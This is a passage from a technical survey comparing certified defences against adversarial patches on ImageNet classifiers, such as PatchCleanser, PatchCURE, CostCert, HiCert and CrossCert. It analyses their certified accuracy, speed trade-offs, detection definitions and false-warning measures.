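The difference between two defences' certified accuracies has a larger margin of error than either figure alone, because both figures have sampling error. For two accuracies near 60%, measured on separate samples of 50,000 images, the margin is about 0.6 points. However, researchers normally test both defences on the same images, and both tend to certify the same easy ones, which makes the real margin smaller. If 10% of the images are certified by exactly one defence, the margin is about 0.3 points. Papers rarely report this percentage, so 0.6 points is a reasonable cautious threshold.

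Most of the differences in the table are far larger than sampling error. PatchCleanser leads Smoothed ViT by 23.8 points, and even ECViT's 1.3-point lead over ViP is too large to be explained by sampling error alone. The 0.1-point difference between Smoothed ViT's two strip widths is within sampling error. PatchCURE's best result, 61.6%, is only 0.5 points above the 61.1% that Xiang, Wu and colleagues measured for PatchCleanser with the same training data, so it's unclear whether PatchCURE is better in that comparison.

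Results also vary between papers for reasons other than sampling error. Saha and colleagues trained and tested PatchCleanser with ViT-B themselves and got 61.2%, 0.9 points below the original figure, using the same type of base model and the same number of masks. The difference probably comes from details of training. Xiang, Wu and colleagues attribute their own lower figure to training data, since the original PatchCleanser classifier had also been trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection. A lead of about one point between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better, and comparisons within a paper are more reliable.

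Results from small samples are much less precise. Xiang and colleagues compared different numbers of masks on 5,000 images, which gives a margin of error of ±1.3 points. For their tests on 500 images, the margin is about ±4 points. Sampling error could explain a three-point difference on 500 images, but not the 17-point drop from one patch to two.

### Where the gains came from

Certified accuracy is 48 points higher for PatchCleanser than for de-randomized smoothing. The two defences differ in certificate, base model and training, and experiments that changed one of these at a time allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed to the gain.

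Better training of the old defence explains about four points of the gain. With the same strips and a ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 18.3%, up from 14.0%. They credit early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that performed best during training.

With only the base model changed, ViT-S, a vision transformer about the same size as ResNet-50, reached 31.6% certified accuracy, and the larger ViT-B reached 38.3%. A transformer can relate any two parts of an image at every layer, so it can focus on the visible strip from the first layer. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first and covers a wider area with each layer, and most of what it processes in such an image is blank. ViT-S was up to 12 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50 at labelling single strips.

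The base model also affects PatchCleanser's certified accuracy, but less. Xiang and colleagues certified 53.0% of images with a ResNet, 53.8% with ResMLP (which uses neither convolutions nor attention) and 62.1% with ViT-B. ResMLP certified slightly more images than the ResNet despite its lower clean accuracy, 79.4% against 81.6%, so a classifier that does better on whole images does not always handle masked ones better.

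Changing the certificate from strip voting to two-mask correctness raised certified accuracy from 38.3% to 62.1% with ViT-B, and from 18.3% to 53.0% with a ResNet. Depending on which change is made first, the certificate accounts for 24 to 35 points and the base model for 9 to 20. These numbers are approximate, because the two groups trained their networks differently, but the certificate made the larger difference in either order. The likely reason is that two-mask correctness lets the classifier receive much more of the image. A 19-pixel strip shows 8.5% of it, whereas two of PatchCleanser's masks together leave at least 83% visible.

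Counting votes more exactly raised certified accuracy by less. With ViT-B and the same 19-pixel strips, Zhou and colleagues reached 41.0% certified accuracy by counting votes position by position. PatchGuard's method, which also discards a group of suspicious votes, raised this to 43.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 70.3% to 68.9%.

### Training on the hardest masks

PatchCleanser certifies an image only if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks. The classifier was trained with Random Cutout, which blanks two squares of 128 by 128 pixels at random places in each training image. Saha and colleagues noticed that classifiers trained this way still failed on some masked images in which the object was clearly recognisable. They proposed training on the pairs of masks under which the classifier performs worst.

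Finding the hardest pair exactly would take 45 model runs per training image for a grid of 3 by 3 masks, and 666 for a grid of 6 by 6. Their method, Greedy Cutout, approximates it in two rounds:

1. Apply each mask on its own, and keep the one that gives the largest classification error.
2. Leave that mask in place, add each of the others in turn, and again keep the worst.

This takes 17 runs for the 3 by 3 grid and 71 for the 6 by 6 grid. A further shortcut finds the worst of the nine large masks, then tries only the four smaller masks that together cover it. Two rounds of this take 26 runs and produce training images with both mask sizes.

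Against a 3% patch, the version with the shortcut raised ViT-B's certified accuracy from 52.5% to 57.7% with 3 by 3 masks, and from 58.1% to 62.3% with 6 by 6 masks. Against a 2% patch, the gains were smaller, from 55.2% to 58.7% and from 61.2% to 63.1%. Against a 1% patch with 6 by 6 masks, the gain was 0.4 points, which is within the sampling error. The gain grows with patch size because larger patches need larger masks, which make the image harder to classify.

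The benefit seems to come from choosing hard masks, not simply from training with masks of the right size. When Saha and colleagues picked masks at random from the sets used for certification, ViT-B reached 58.3% against the 3% patch with 6 by 6 masks, about the same as with Random Cutout. An exhaustive search for the worst pair did no better than the greedy search, with 57.9% versus 57.7% for the 3 by 3 grid.

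Training with Greedy Cutout reduced ViT-B's clean accuracy from 83.2% to 82.0% with 6 by 6 masks and a 2% patch. A user who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the original training, since that model correctly classifies about 600 more of the 50,000 benign images, even though the Greedy Cutout model certifies about 950 more.

### PatchCURE and the cost in speed

PatchCleanser is slow because every masked copy of the image goes through the entire network. PatchCURE avoids some of this work by splitting the network in two. The first part runs once on the unmasked image. The defence then masks the resulting features, and only the second part runs again for each mask.

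In an ordinary vision transformer this would be unsafe, because a patch can influence every feature after a single layer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues therefore restrict the first part so that each feature depends on only a small region of the image. If the patch is *p* pixels wide, each region is *r* pixels wide and neighbouring regions are *s* pixels apart, the patch can corrupt at most

⌈(*p* + *r* − 1) / *s*⌉

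regions along that axis. ViT-B divides the image into 14 by 14 squares, each 16 pixels wide. One version of PatchCURE groups them into seven strips, each 32 pixels wide and as long as the image, and lets squares exchange information only within their strip. A 32-pixel patch can then corrupt at most two of the seven strips. A mask that hides all the corrupted features removes the patch's influence completely, so PatchCleanser's proof works as before, with features in place of pixels.

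The split can come after any of the 12 layers. A late split is fast, because almost nothing has to run twice, but the restricted layers make the classifier less accurate. With no restricted layers, PatchCURE masks the image itself, as PatchCleanser does. Xiang, Wu and colleagues measured these results for a 2% patch on a single workstation graphics processor:

| Version | Region size in pixels | Layers that run only once | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
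|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B without a defence | – | – | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE | 32 × 224 | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE | 16 × 224 | 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| PatchCURE | 32 × 224 | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE | 32 × 224 | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| PatchCURE | 16 × 224 | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| PatchCURE | 32 × 32 | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser, efficient version | – | 0 | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
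| PatchCleanser, robust version | – | 0 | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

PatchCURE's main advance is in its fast versions, which certified 44% to 47% of the images at almost the speed of an undefended classifier. PatchGuard, the best earlier defence at that speed, certified 26.0%.

With regions of 32 by 224 pixels, moving the split from the last layer to the start makes the defence ten times slower and adds only 3.6 points of certified accuracy, along with 3.9 points of clean accuracy. Switching from strips to square regions slows it by another factor of ten but adds 13.8 points of certified accuracy. Strips probably do worse because masks that run the full length of the image hide too much of the object.

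In the table reported by Xiang, Wu and colleagues, the efficient version of PatchCleanser processed 12.5 images per second with 55.1% certified accuracy. It was faster and more robust than the PatchCURE version that processed 8.3 images per second, though its clean accuracy was half a point lower. This doesn't quite support their claim that PatchCURE performs best at every level of speed. The table lists only some of the possible versions, so a better one may exist in that speed range. They also treat PatchCleanser as a special case of PatchCURE, which makes the claim harder to refute.

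Using a larger base model also trades speed for accuracy. ViT-L, split after the last of its 24 layers, reached 80.3% clean accuracy and 47.7% certified accuracy at 58 images per second. ViT-B with an earlier split is about as accurate at the same speed and needs less than half the memory.

### Certifying a place in the top *k*

All the scores so far require the defence to return exactly one label. Some systems return a short list, such as a shopping app that shows several products matching a photograph, and for these it may be enough that the right label stays on the list. An image has a top-*k* certificate if its true label is among the first *k* labels for every patched image in A(*x*). Top-*k* certified accuracy is the share of all test images with such a certificate, so ordinary certified accuracy is the case *k* = 1. Longer lists also suit ImageNet photographs that show several objects,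 since a classifier that ranks "monitor" first and "mouse" second for a photograph of a desk with both is not really mistaken.

Voting defences count votes for every label, so they also produce a ranking. Earlier methods certified that the true label would stay in the top *k* by comparing it with each rival separately and counting how many rivals could overtake it. This overestimates the attacker's power, because a patch that touches Δ pieces controls only Δ votes in total, while each comparison assumes that all Δ votes go to that one rival. With 1,000 classes, the comparisons in effect give the attacker 999Δ votes.

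CostCert, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, counts the votes only once. For a given patch position, let *a*(*c*) be the number of votes for label *c* from pieces that the patch does not touch. Order the rivals by these votes, so that *r*₁ has the most, *r*₂ the next most, and so on. To push the true label *y* out of the top *k*, the attacker must bring at least *k* rivals level with it, because CostCert assumes that ties go against the true label. The cheapest way is to choose the *k* rivals that are already closest, which costs

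C*ₖ* = the sum of max(0, *a*(*y*) − *a*(*rᵢ*)) for *i* = 1 to *k*

votes. This is a slightly rearranged form of their formula. If C*ₖ* is greater than Δ at every patch position, the attacker can never afford the attack, and the image has a top-*k* certificate.

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, 17 pieces give 9 votes to "panda", 4 to "dog" and 4 to "cat", and a patch can touch three pieces. In the worst case, all three had voted "panda", which leaves 6, 4 and 4 untouched votes. The older method considers each rival separately, and because either could rise to 7, it cannot rule out "panda" falling to third place. But bringing both rivals up to 6 would take four votes, and the attacker controls only three, so "panda" stays in the top two. It has no top-1 certificate, because the attacker could give all three votes to "dog", which would then lead 7 to 6.

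C*ₖ* never decreases as *k* grows, so an image with a top-2 certificate also has a top-3 certificate. The smallest *k* that certifies an image therefore summarises its guarantee, and CostCert finds it by adding rivals one at a time until the cost exceeds Δ. The guarantee weakens as the patch grows. For one photograph of a marmot, the smallest *k* was 1 against a 16-pixel patch, 4 against 48 pixels and 11 against 80 pixels. Once the votes are available, finding the smallest *k* for every image in the validation set takes 1,048 seconds in total.

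Against a 2% patch, with ViT-B and 19-pixel strips, Zhou and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet:

| *k* | Clean accuracy, CostCert | Certified accuracy, CostCert | Certified accuracy, separate comparisons | Certified accuracy, PatchGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 41.0% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 52.8% | 47.2% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 59.4% | 49.8% | 57.1% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 63.6% | 51.2% | 60.0% |
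| 5 | 87.7% | 66.4% | 52.1% | 62.2% |

The first two methods use the same votes and differ only in the certificate, so the 14.3-point gap between them at *k* = 5 is entirely due to the better way of counting votes. At *k* = 1 an attacker has to bring only one rival label level with the true one, and the two methods give the same result. PatchGuard also compares labels separately but discards some votes first, which gives it a lead at *k* = 1. At *k* = 2 it trails CostCert by 0.3 points, which is within the sampling error, and from *k* = 3 CostCert is clearly ahead.

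For a system that has to act on a single label, CostCert's relevant figure is 41.0%, below PatchCleanser's 62.1%. CostCert's 66.4% at *k* = 5 is not an improvement on PatchCleanser's result, because it allows up to four wrong labels to rank above the right one.

The advantage is greatest for large patches. A patch of 96 by 96 pixels, or 18% of the image, is just over the 93-pixel limit for strip voting, so no image can have a top-1 certificate. The patch touches up to 114 of the 224 strips, which leaves at most 110 votes that the attacker can't change. Comparing the true label with each rival separately guarantees only that it is among all 1,000 labels, because each of the 999 rivals could get those 114 votes. But the attacker would need 220 votes to bring two rivals up to 110 each, so a true label that keeps 110 votes is certain to stay in the top two. Zhou and colleagues found 2,365 validation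 images, 4.7% of the total, on which all 224 strips vote correctly, and CostCert certifies all of them with *k* = 2.

The same arithmetic gives the largest patch that a top-2 certificate can handle. If all 224 votes are correct, the condition is 2 × (224 − Δ) > Δ, so Δ can be at most 149 and the patch at most 131 pixels wide.

Few images have unanimous votes, but many others keep a useful guarantee for slightly longer lists of labels. Zhou and colleagues tested lists of 5 and 10 labels on ImageNet, the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 and a set of German road signs. Against a 96-pixel patch, CostCert certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of the images, depending on the dataset and the length of the list, while PatchGuard certified none. Their abstract highlights the 57.3%, which may not be a result for ImageNet.

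## Certified accuracy of defences that raise a warning

A detection defence certifies an image if it can prove that every harmful version of the image triggers a warning. The highest published certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image is 82.4%, compared with about 63% for recovery defences. But researchers disagree about which labels must trigger a warning and which certified images to count, and a stricter way of counting reduces the 82.4% to 13.7%.

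### Which labels must trigger a warning

Two definitions of certified detection are in use. Minority Reports, PatchGuard++, ScaleCert and HiCert use the guarantee given earlier, a warning for every label that differs from the true label *y*. PatchCensor, ViP and CrossCert require a warning only when the patch has changed the label that the classifier gives to the benign image:

if *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*), then the defence warns on *x*′, for every *x*′ in A(*x*).

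If the classifier labels the benign image correctly, *f*(*x*) equals *y* and the definitions are the same. They can differ when that label is wrong. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a mud turtle, and all its masked copies, "terrapin". If a patch changes the label to "teapot", the copy that hides the patch is still labelled "terrapin", and the disagreement triggers a warning. The photograph is therefore certified under the label-change definition. It is not certified under the true-label definition, because A(*x*) includes the benign image, which already has a wrong label and triggers no warning. An attacker can also add a patch that leaves the wrong label unchanged and triggers no warning.

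*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) gives figures that show how many images this affects. Against a 2% patch, 75.9% of the ImageNet images pass its check, which requires the whole image and all its masked copies to receive the same label. That label is correct for 69.4% of all images. The other 6.5%, or about 3,250 of the 50,000 validation images, pass with an incorrect label, so they have a certificate under the label-change definition but not under the true-label one. The choice of definition therefore changes the certified ratio but not certified accuracy, which is 69.4% either way because it counts only correctly labelled images.

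The opposite case, in which an image meets only the true-label definition, occurs only when the classifier mislabels the image but gives all its masked copies the true label. This hardly ever happens in practice. Zhou and colleagues, who proposed HiCert in December 2025, found no such image for a 2% patch among the 8,751 validation images that their main classifier mislabelled.

They prefer the true-label definition because they think the label-change definition underestimates the attacker, who may know the true label and be content to preserve a mistake. In their example, a classifier mistakes a cliff warning sign for a sign that lifts the speed limit. The defence raises a warning at first, but an attacker adds a patch that suppresses it and keeps the wrong label. The label-change definition does not count this as a failure because the label has not changed.

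The case for the label-change definition is that it separates the attacker's influence from the classifier's own errors. Huang and colleagues argue that if the copy that hides the patch gets a wrong label, the cause is an imperfect classifier, and researchers can estimate how often this happens from benign test images. The definition also matches the usual notion of robustness, in which a prediction stays the same under attack. Because the check does not use the true label, a defence can run it on images that arrive after deployment.

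However, an image that passes the check after deployment may still contain a successful patch. Huang and colleagues found a photograph of a mud turtle for which the classifier labelled the whole image and its masked copies "mud turtle" 69 times and "terrapin" 53 times. After they changed the pixels in one region, all 122 labels were "terrapin", so the defence gave no warning. This doesn't contradict either guarantee, because the unaltered photograph had failed the check and was never certified.

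They accept this risk because such an attack needs a copy that is mislabelled even with the patch hidden, and they estimate that the share of images with such a copy is at most one minus certified accuracy. For a 2% patch, this upper bound is 30.6%, which is high for a system where errors are dangerous. The true-label definition is more useful to someone who acts on the label, since a wrong label does the same harm whether or not a patch caused it.

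### Certified images that trigger a warning themselves

Neither definition specifies whether a defence may warn on the benign image it has certified. *CrossCert* lists Minority Reports, PatchGuard++ and ScaleCert among the defences whose certified accuracy excludes images that trigger such a warning. The results for PatchCensor, ViP, CrossCert and HiCert include them.

Certified accuracy can either include or exclude unpatched images that are labelled correctly but trigger a warning. One reason to exclude them is that the warning makes the label unusable. However, a certificate concerns only whether an attack can go unnoticed, and the false alert ratio separately measures unnecessary warnings, so counting these images is also reasonable. A reader has to know which count a paper uses.

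For one-mask agreement, certified accuracy is the same whether or not warned images are counted, because a correctly labelled, consistent image raises no warning. Clean accuracy does change, because the papers that leave warned images out of certified accuracy also leave them out of clean accuracy. A correctly labelled image then counts towards clean accuracy only if all its masked copies agree with it, which is also the condition for certification, so the two accuracies are equal. For the main classifier in the HiCert experiments, clean accuracy would be 69.3% instead of 82.5%.

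This may partly explain why ScaleCert's certified accuracy, 55.4%, seems so close to its clean accuracy, 58.5%.

### The rules of PatchGuard++ and HiCert

PatchGuard++ and HiCert both extend one-mask agreement by comparing the classifier's confidence on the masked copies with a threshold τ. Confidence is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it returns. PatchGuard++ ignores disagreements with confidence below τ, which reduces false warnings. HiCert instead treats confidence below τ as a reason to warn, which lets it certify more images.

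| | PatchGuard++ | HiCert |
|---|---|---|
| Warns if | some masked copy has a different label from the whole image, with confidence above τ | some masked copy has a different label from the whole image, or has the same label with confidence below τ |
| Certifies a benign image if | every masked copy has the true label, with confidence above τ | every wrongly labelled masked copy has confidence below τ |
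| As τ rises | fewer warnings and fewer certified images | more warnings and more certified images |
| At τ = 0 | same as one-mask agreement | same as one-mask agreement |
| At τ = 1 | never warns and certifies nothing | warns on every image and certifies every image |

PatchGuard++ can certify only consistent images whose masked copies are all classified with high confidence. The proof is the same as for one-mask agreement, but also takes confidence into account. The copy that hides the patch is still given the true label with high confidence, so if the whole image is given a wrong label, the disagreement is strong enough to trigger a warning.

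HiCert can also certify inconsistent images. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a 50 km/h sign and 30 of its 36 masked copies, but labels the other six "100 km/h" with confidence of at most 0.6. One-mask agreement cannot certify this image, because an attacker could put the patch under one of those six masks and try to change the label of the whole image and all the other copies to "100 km/h". If this works, all the labels agree and the defence raises no warning.

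With τ = 0.8, HiCert does warn. In the copy where the mask covers the patch, nothing the attacker changed is visible, so the classifier still labels that copy "100 km/h" with confidence of at most 0.6, which is below τ. The attacker can raise the confidence only of copies that show the patch.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let *x* be a benign image that HiCert has certified, *x*′ a harmful version of it, and *M*\* a mask that hides the whole patch. The masked copies *x* ⊙ *M*\* and *x*′ ⊙ *M*\* are identical, so the classifier gives them the same label, right or wrong, with the same confidence.

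1. If the label is right, it differs from the label of *x*′, which is wrong because *x*′ is harmful. HiCert warns because the labels disagree.
2. If the label is wrong, its confidence is below τ, because *x* passed the check. The label may differ from that of *x*′, in which case HiCert warns because of the disagreement. If the two labels are the same, HiCert warns because a copy that agrees with *x*′ has confidence below τ.

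The proof doesn't depend on whether the classifier labels the benign image correctly. If HiCert certifies a mislabelled image, it also warns on that image without a patch, because the unpatched image counts as one of its own harmful versions. Consistent images always pass the check because they have no wrongly labelled copies, so HiCert certifies every image that one-mask agreement certifies with the same classifier and masks. HiCert needs no extra model runs, because the classifier computes a confidence along with each label.

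At τ = 0, a single wrongly labelled copy makes an image fail the check, and the warning depends only on disagreement, because no confidence is below 0. At τ = 1, every image passes and triggers a warning, because every confidence is below 1. Between these extremes, raising τ can add certified images but never remove them, so certified accuracy alone can't show which τ is best.

HiCert's gain at a moderate τ depends on how confident the classifier is when it mislabels masked copies of an image. Zhou and colleagues took 5,000 random ImageNet images and, for each inconsistent one, recorded the classifier's highest confidence on a mislabelled copy. These values were spread widely between 0 and 1, without a peak near 1, so a threshold of 0.8 was enough to certify many inconsistent images.

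### Published results for a 2% patch

The table lists results for earlier detection defences on ImageNet. The Minority Reports row gives results for an adaptation by Huang and colleagues, who replaced the original masks with PatchCensor's to make the defence fast enough. The PatchGuard++ row gives results for the best of the four published thresholds.

| Defence | Base model | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
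|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | BagNet | 62.9% | 39.0% |
| ScaleCert | Convolutional network | 58.5% | 55.4% |
| Minority Reports, adapted | ResNet-50 | 75.5% | 56.3% |
| CrossCert | ViT-B | 81.8% | 63.2% |
| PatchCensor | ViT-B | 82.7% | 69.4% |
| ViP | MAE | 83.7% | 74.6% |

MAE (masked autoencoder) is a vision transformer that first learns to fill in hidden parts of images. The HiCert paper lists 64.8% for CrossCert, but *CrossCert* reports 63.15%.

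PatchCensor hides parts of an image inside the vision transformer, which divides the image into squares 16 pixels wide. The hidden squares have no effect on the others. A patch *w* pixels wide touches at most ⌈*w*/16⌉ + 1 squares along each axis, so a 32-pixel patch touches at most three. PatchCensor therefore hides a block of three by three squares at a time. Sliding this block one square at a time gives 12 × 12 = 144 masks. PatchCensor uses the same masks for all patches from 17 to 32 pixels wide, so its scores against patches covering 1% and 2% of the image are identical.

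Zhou and colleagues note in the HiCert paper that the main tables in the published version of PatchCensor gave results for different measures under the same names, and that a later version corrected this. The 69.4% comes from the corrected version, but its main table pairs that figure with a clean accuracy of 81.8%, which belongs to a different classifier. In the detailed results, the original classifier has a clean accuracy of 81.8% and a certified accuracy of 67.2%. After further training on images with square areas hidden, these rise to 82.7% and 69.4%. For a set of German road signs, one table gives a certified accuracy of 83.7% and another gives 70.3% for the same patch size. Zhou and colleagues used the lower figure.

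In CrossCert's runs of the original code, PatchCensor certified 66.2% of the images and ViP certified 74.0%. ViP's result is close to its published one. PatchCensor's is 3.2 points below its published result but only one point below the figure without further training, so the gap is probably due to different training.

PatchCensor and ViP certify images using the same condition, and the CrossCert team suspect that much of the difference in their results comes from the base model. Training on masked images also seems to matter. In the HiCert experiments, one-mask agreement with MAE and PatchCleanser's 36 masks reached 69.3% certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues had reached 74.3% with the same number of masks and a ViT-B trained on images with blanked-out squares.

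Detection's advantage over recovery is largest for large patches. Against a patch covering a quarter of the image, PatchCensor certifies 45.6% of images, whereas PatchCleanser certifies 20.5%. The two guarantees differ, so the higher percentage does not make PatchCensor the better defence.

### HiCert on a shared base model

To compare the certificates themselves, Zhou and colleagues ran one-mask agreement, PatchGuard++ and HiCert with the same MAE classifier and the same 36 masks. The classifier correctly labels 82.5% of benign images. The table gives certified accuracy against a 2% patch, and its last column counts only the certified images on which HiCert does not warn.

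| τ | PatchGuard++ | HiCert | HiCert, without warned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-mask agreement) | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 77.9% | 61.4% |
| 0.6 | 57.0% | 80.0% | 57.0% |
| 0.7 | 51.5% | 81.2% | 51.5% |
| 0.8 | 42.4% | 82.0% | 42.4% |
| 0.9 | 13.7% | 82.4% | 13.7% |

HiCert's certified accuracy, as Zhou and colleagues count it, is within 0.1 points of the classifier's clean accuracy at τ = 0.9. Its certified ratio is higher because HiCert also certifies most of the images that the classifier gets wrong. This ratio rises from 81.6% at τ = 0.5 to 97.5% at τ = 0.9.

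If warned images are left out, HiCert has exactly the same scores as PatchGuard++. This is because HiCert gives no warning on a correctly labelled image only if every masked copy has the true label with confidence of at least τ, which is also PatchGuard++'s condition for certifying the image, apart from exact ties. All these images are consistent, so HiCert can never score higher than one-mask agreement by this stricter count. Its gain comes entirely from images on which it warns even when there is no patch.

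That gain is still useful because an attacker who patches one of these images cannot get a wrong label without triggering a warning. One-mask agreement does not guarantee this for many of them. Whether the extra protection justifies the extra false warnings depends on how much trouble a warning causes the user.

HiCert's scores depend heavily on the base model. At τ = 0.8, it certified 82.0% with MAE but less with the two other classifiers that Zhou and colleagues tried. The paper reports 70.1% with ViT-B and 73.6% with ResNet-50, but these two figures are probably swapped. The same passage gives PatchGuard++ 57.8% with ResNet-50, above the 55.9% for one-mask agreement, which is impossible because PatchGuard++ certifies only some of the images that one-mask agreement does. Swapping the figures removes the contradiction and fits the results for other patch sizes. HiCert would then score 73.6%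 with ViT-B, against 64.9% for one-mask agreement, and 70.1% with ResNet-50, against 55.9%.

Both classifiers are nearly as accurate as MAE on benign images, at 81.7% and 80.4%, so clean accuracy explains little of the difference. A more likely reason is that MAE tends to be less confident. Against a 16-pixel patch with τ = 0.8, PatchGuard++ certified 62.1% of the images with ViT-B and 45.1% with MAE, although MAE had more consistent images. MAE must therefore often label masked copies correctly but with confidence below 0.8. If its confidence is also low when it labels copies wrongly, HiCert can certify more images.

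The same τ can have different effects on different classifiers. Dividing a classifier's scores by a constant greater than 1 would lower all its confidence values without changing any label. HiCert's certified accuracy at τ = 0.8 would then rise, and it would raise more warnings, even though the classifier itself would be no more accurate. A fair comparison of base models would need a separate τ for each, chosen so that HiCert warns equally often on benign images.

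With MAE, HiCert's certified accuracy falls slowly as the patch grows. Zhou and colleagues report each defence's score against a 112-pixel patch as a percentage of its score against a 16-pixel one. HiCert keeps more than 90% of its original 82.1%, so it still certifies at least 73.9% of the images. One-mask agreement keeps 65.6% of its original 71.7%, or about 47% of the images. Larger masks produce more wrongly labelled copies, but HiCert can tolerate those labelled with low confidence.

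Changing the patch shape also has little effect on HiCert's certified accuracy. On 5,000 random images, with the attacker limited to 1% of the pixels, HiCert certified 82.0% against one square, 81.1% against any single rectangle and 80.2% against two squares. PatchCleanser lost 18 points when it had to cover rectangles. HiCert lost less partly because its rule lets it keep certifying images by warning on more of them.

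### The right label with no warning

With all the masking defences above, an attacker may be able to set off warnings at will. CrossCert offers a stronger guarantee for some images, which its authors call unwavering certification. If D is the defended classifier, the guarantee for an image *x* is

D(*x*′) = D(*x*), and the defence does not warn on *x*′, for every *x*′ in A(*x*).

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a self-service passport counter, which should still recognise a traveller whose face is partly injured or covered, without calling an officer. An image with this guarantee also meets the label-change definition of certified detection, because no patch can change its label. If the label is correct, the image also meets the true-label definition.

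CrossCert runs two recovery defences on each image. One is the modified version of PatchCleanser that runs the second round of masking for every mask, and the other is a strip-voting defence. CrossCert returns PatchCleanser's label, and warns if the voting defence returns a different label or if PatchCleanser falls back on the majority label.

An image is unwavering if both defences certify it and give it the same label. No patch can then change either label, so the two defences cannot trigger a warning by disagreeing. Falling back on the majority label also causes a warning, but the modified PatchCleanser never does this for an image it has certified.

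With ViT-B, 44.68% of the ImageNet images are both correctly labelled and unwavering against a 1% patch. The figure falls to 39.52% for a 2% patch and 35.48% for a 3% patch. Voting is probably the main limit, because PatchCleanser alone certified 57.8% of the images against a 2% patch in these tests, while strip voting with ViT-B certifies only around 40% in other work.

For ordinary detection, CrossCert needs less. An attacker who wants to avoid a warning has to make both defences return the same wrong label with the same patch. Take an image to which both defences give the same label when there is no patch. For each patch position, CrossCert works out which wrong labels an attacker might obtain from each defence:

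- **PatchCleanser:** a wrong label is possible only if the benign image already receives it under one or two masks that together hide the patch position.
- **Voting:** a wrong label is possible only if it can at least draw level with the benign label when votes are counted position by position.

CrossCert certifies an image if there is no patch position at which both defences could output the same wrong label. This gives a certified accuracy of 63.2% for a 2% patch. A simpler version, which requires at least one of the two defences to certify the image in full, reaches 61.1%, so comparing the possible labels adds about two percentage points.

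CrossCert certifies fewer images for detection than ViP, but only CrossCert can prove for some of them that an attacker cannot trigger a warning. It also takes longer to run than ViP. Certifying the validation set took about 41 hours on a machine with four graphics cards, and PatchCleanser's masking took most of that time.

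## False warnings and the reliability of predictions without a warning

Certified accuracy alone isn't enough to rank detection defences, because a defence can raise it by warning more often. With the MAE classifier from the HiCert experiments, a useless defence that warned on every image would score 82.5%, more than HiCert at any published threshold.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, which deals with small changes spread over a whole image. A detector that always warns meets their definition of a certified detector, so they report the share of clean images rejected as well as the share of attacks caught. In one test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, a detector caught at least 99% of attacks but rejected 93.6% of clean images. Training the classifier to resist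 attacks reduced the rejection rate for clean images to 32.2%.

False alarms matter much less for recovery defences than for detection defences, which leave the user to deal with the alarm. PatchGuard, a recovery defence, looks for a suspicious region and masks it before choosing a label, so the user still gets a label after a false alarm, and it is usually right. *PatchGuard* (2020) reports that on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the most sensitive setting flagged a region in every clean image, yet clean accuracy was only 0.5 points lower than at the least sensitive setting.

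### Eight kinds of benign image

Benign images fall into eight cases, depending on whether the label is correct, whether the defence warns, and whether the image is certified. Zhou and colleagues counted the cases on the ImageNet validation set for a 2% patch, using MAE and 36 masks. The last three columns give the percentage of images in each case.

| Case | Correct label | Warning | Certified | One-mask agreement | HiCert, τ = 0.8 | PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 |
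|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 0.0 | 39.6 | 0.0 |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | 69.3 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | 13.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | yes | no | no | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | 0.0 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| 6 | no | no | yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 | no | yes | no | 10.9 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| 8 | no | no | no | 6.6 | 1.1 | 17.2 |

Case 2 is the best outcome, a correct label with a certificate and no warning. Case 8 is the worst, since the label is wrong and the user gets no warning.

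Some of the zeros follow from the definitions. Case 6 is empty for every sound defence under the true-label definition, because a certified image with a wrong label must trigger a warning. Case 4 is empty for one-mask agreement and HiCert, because both certify every correctly labelled image for which they give no warning.

HiCert and PatchGuard++ treat the same 39.6% of images in opposite ways. HiCert certifies them and warns, while PatchGuard++ does neither.

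### Calculating the three ratios

Let *c*₁ to *c*₈ be the shares of images in the eight cases. Clean accuracy is *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄, and certified accuracy is *c*₁ + *c*₂. The measures of warnings are

false alert ratio = (*c*₁ + *c*₃) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄)

silent accuracy = (*c*₂ + *c*₄) / (*c*₂ + *c*₄ + *c*₆ + *c*₈)

false silent ratio = (*c*₆ + *c*₈) / (*c*₅ + *c*₆ + *c*₇ + *c*₈)

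For one-mask agreement, the false alert ratio is 13.2 / 82.5, or 16.0%. Silent accuracy is 69.3 / 75.9, or 91.3%. The false silent ratio is 6.6 / 17.5, or 37.7%, slightly below the published 37.9% because the table rounds the shares. The published figures for all three defences are:

| Measure | One-mask agreement | HiCert, τ = 0.8 | PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 69.3% | 82.0% | 42.4% |
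| False alert ratio | 16.0% | 48.6% | 0.7% |
| Silent accuracy | 91.3% | 97.5% | 82.7% |
| False silent ratio | 37.9% | 6.1% | 98.3% |
| Correct, certified and free of warnings | 69.3% | 42.4% | 42.4% |

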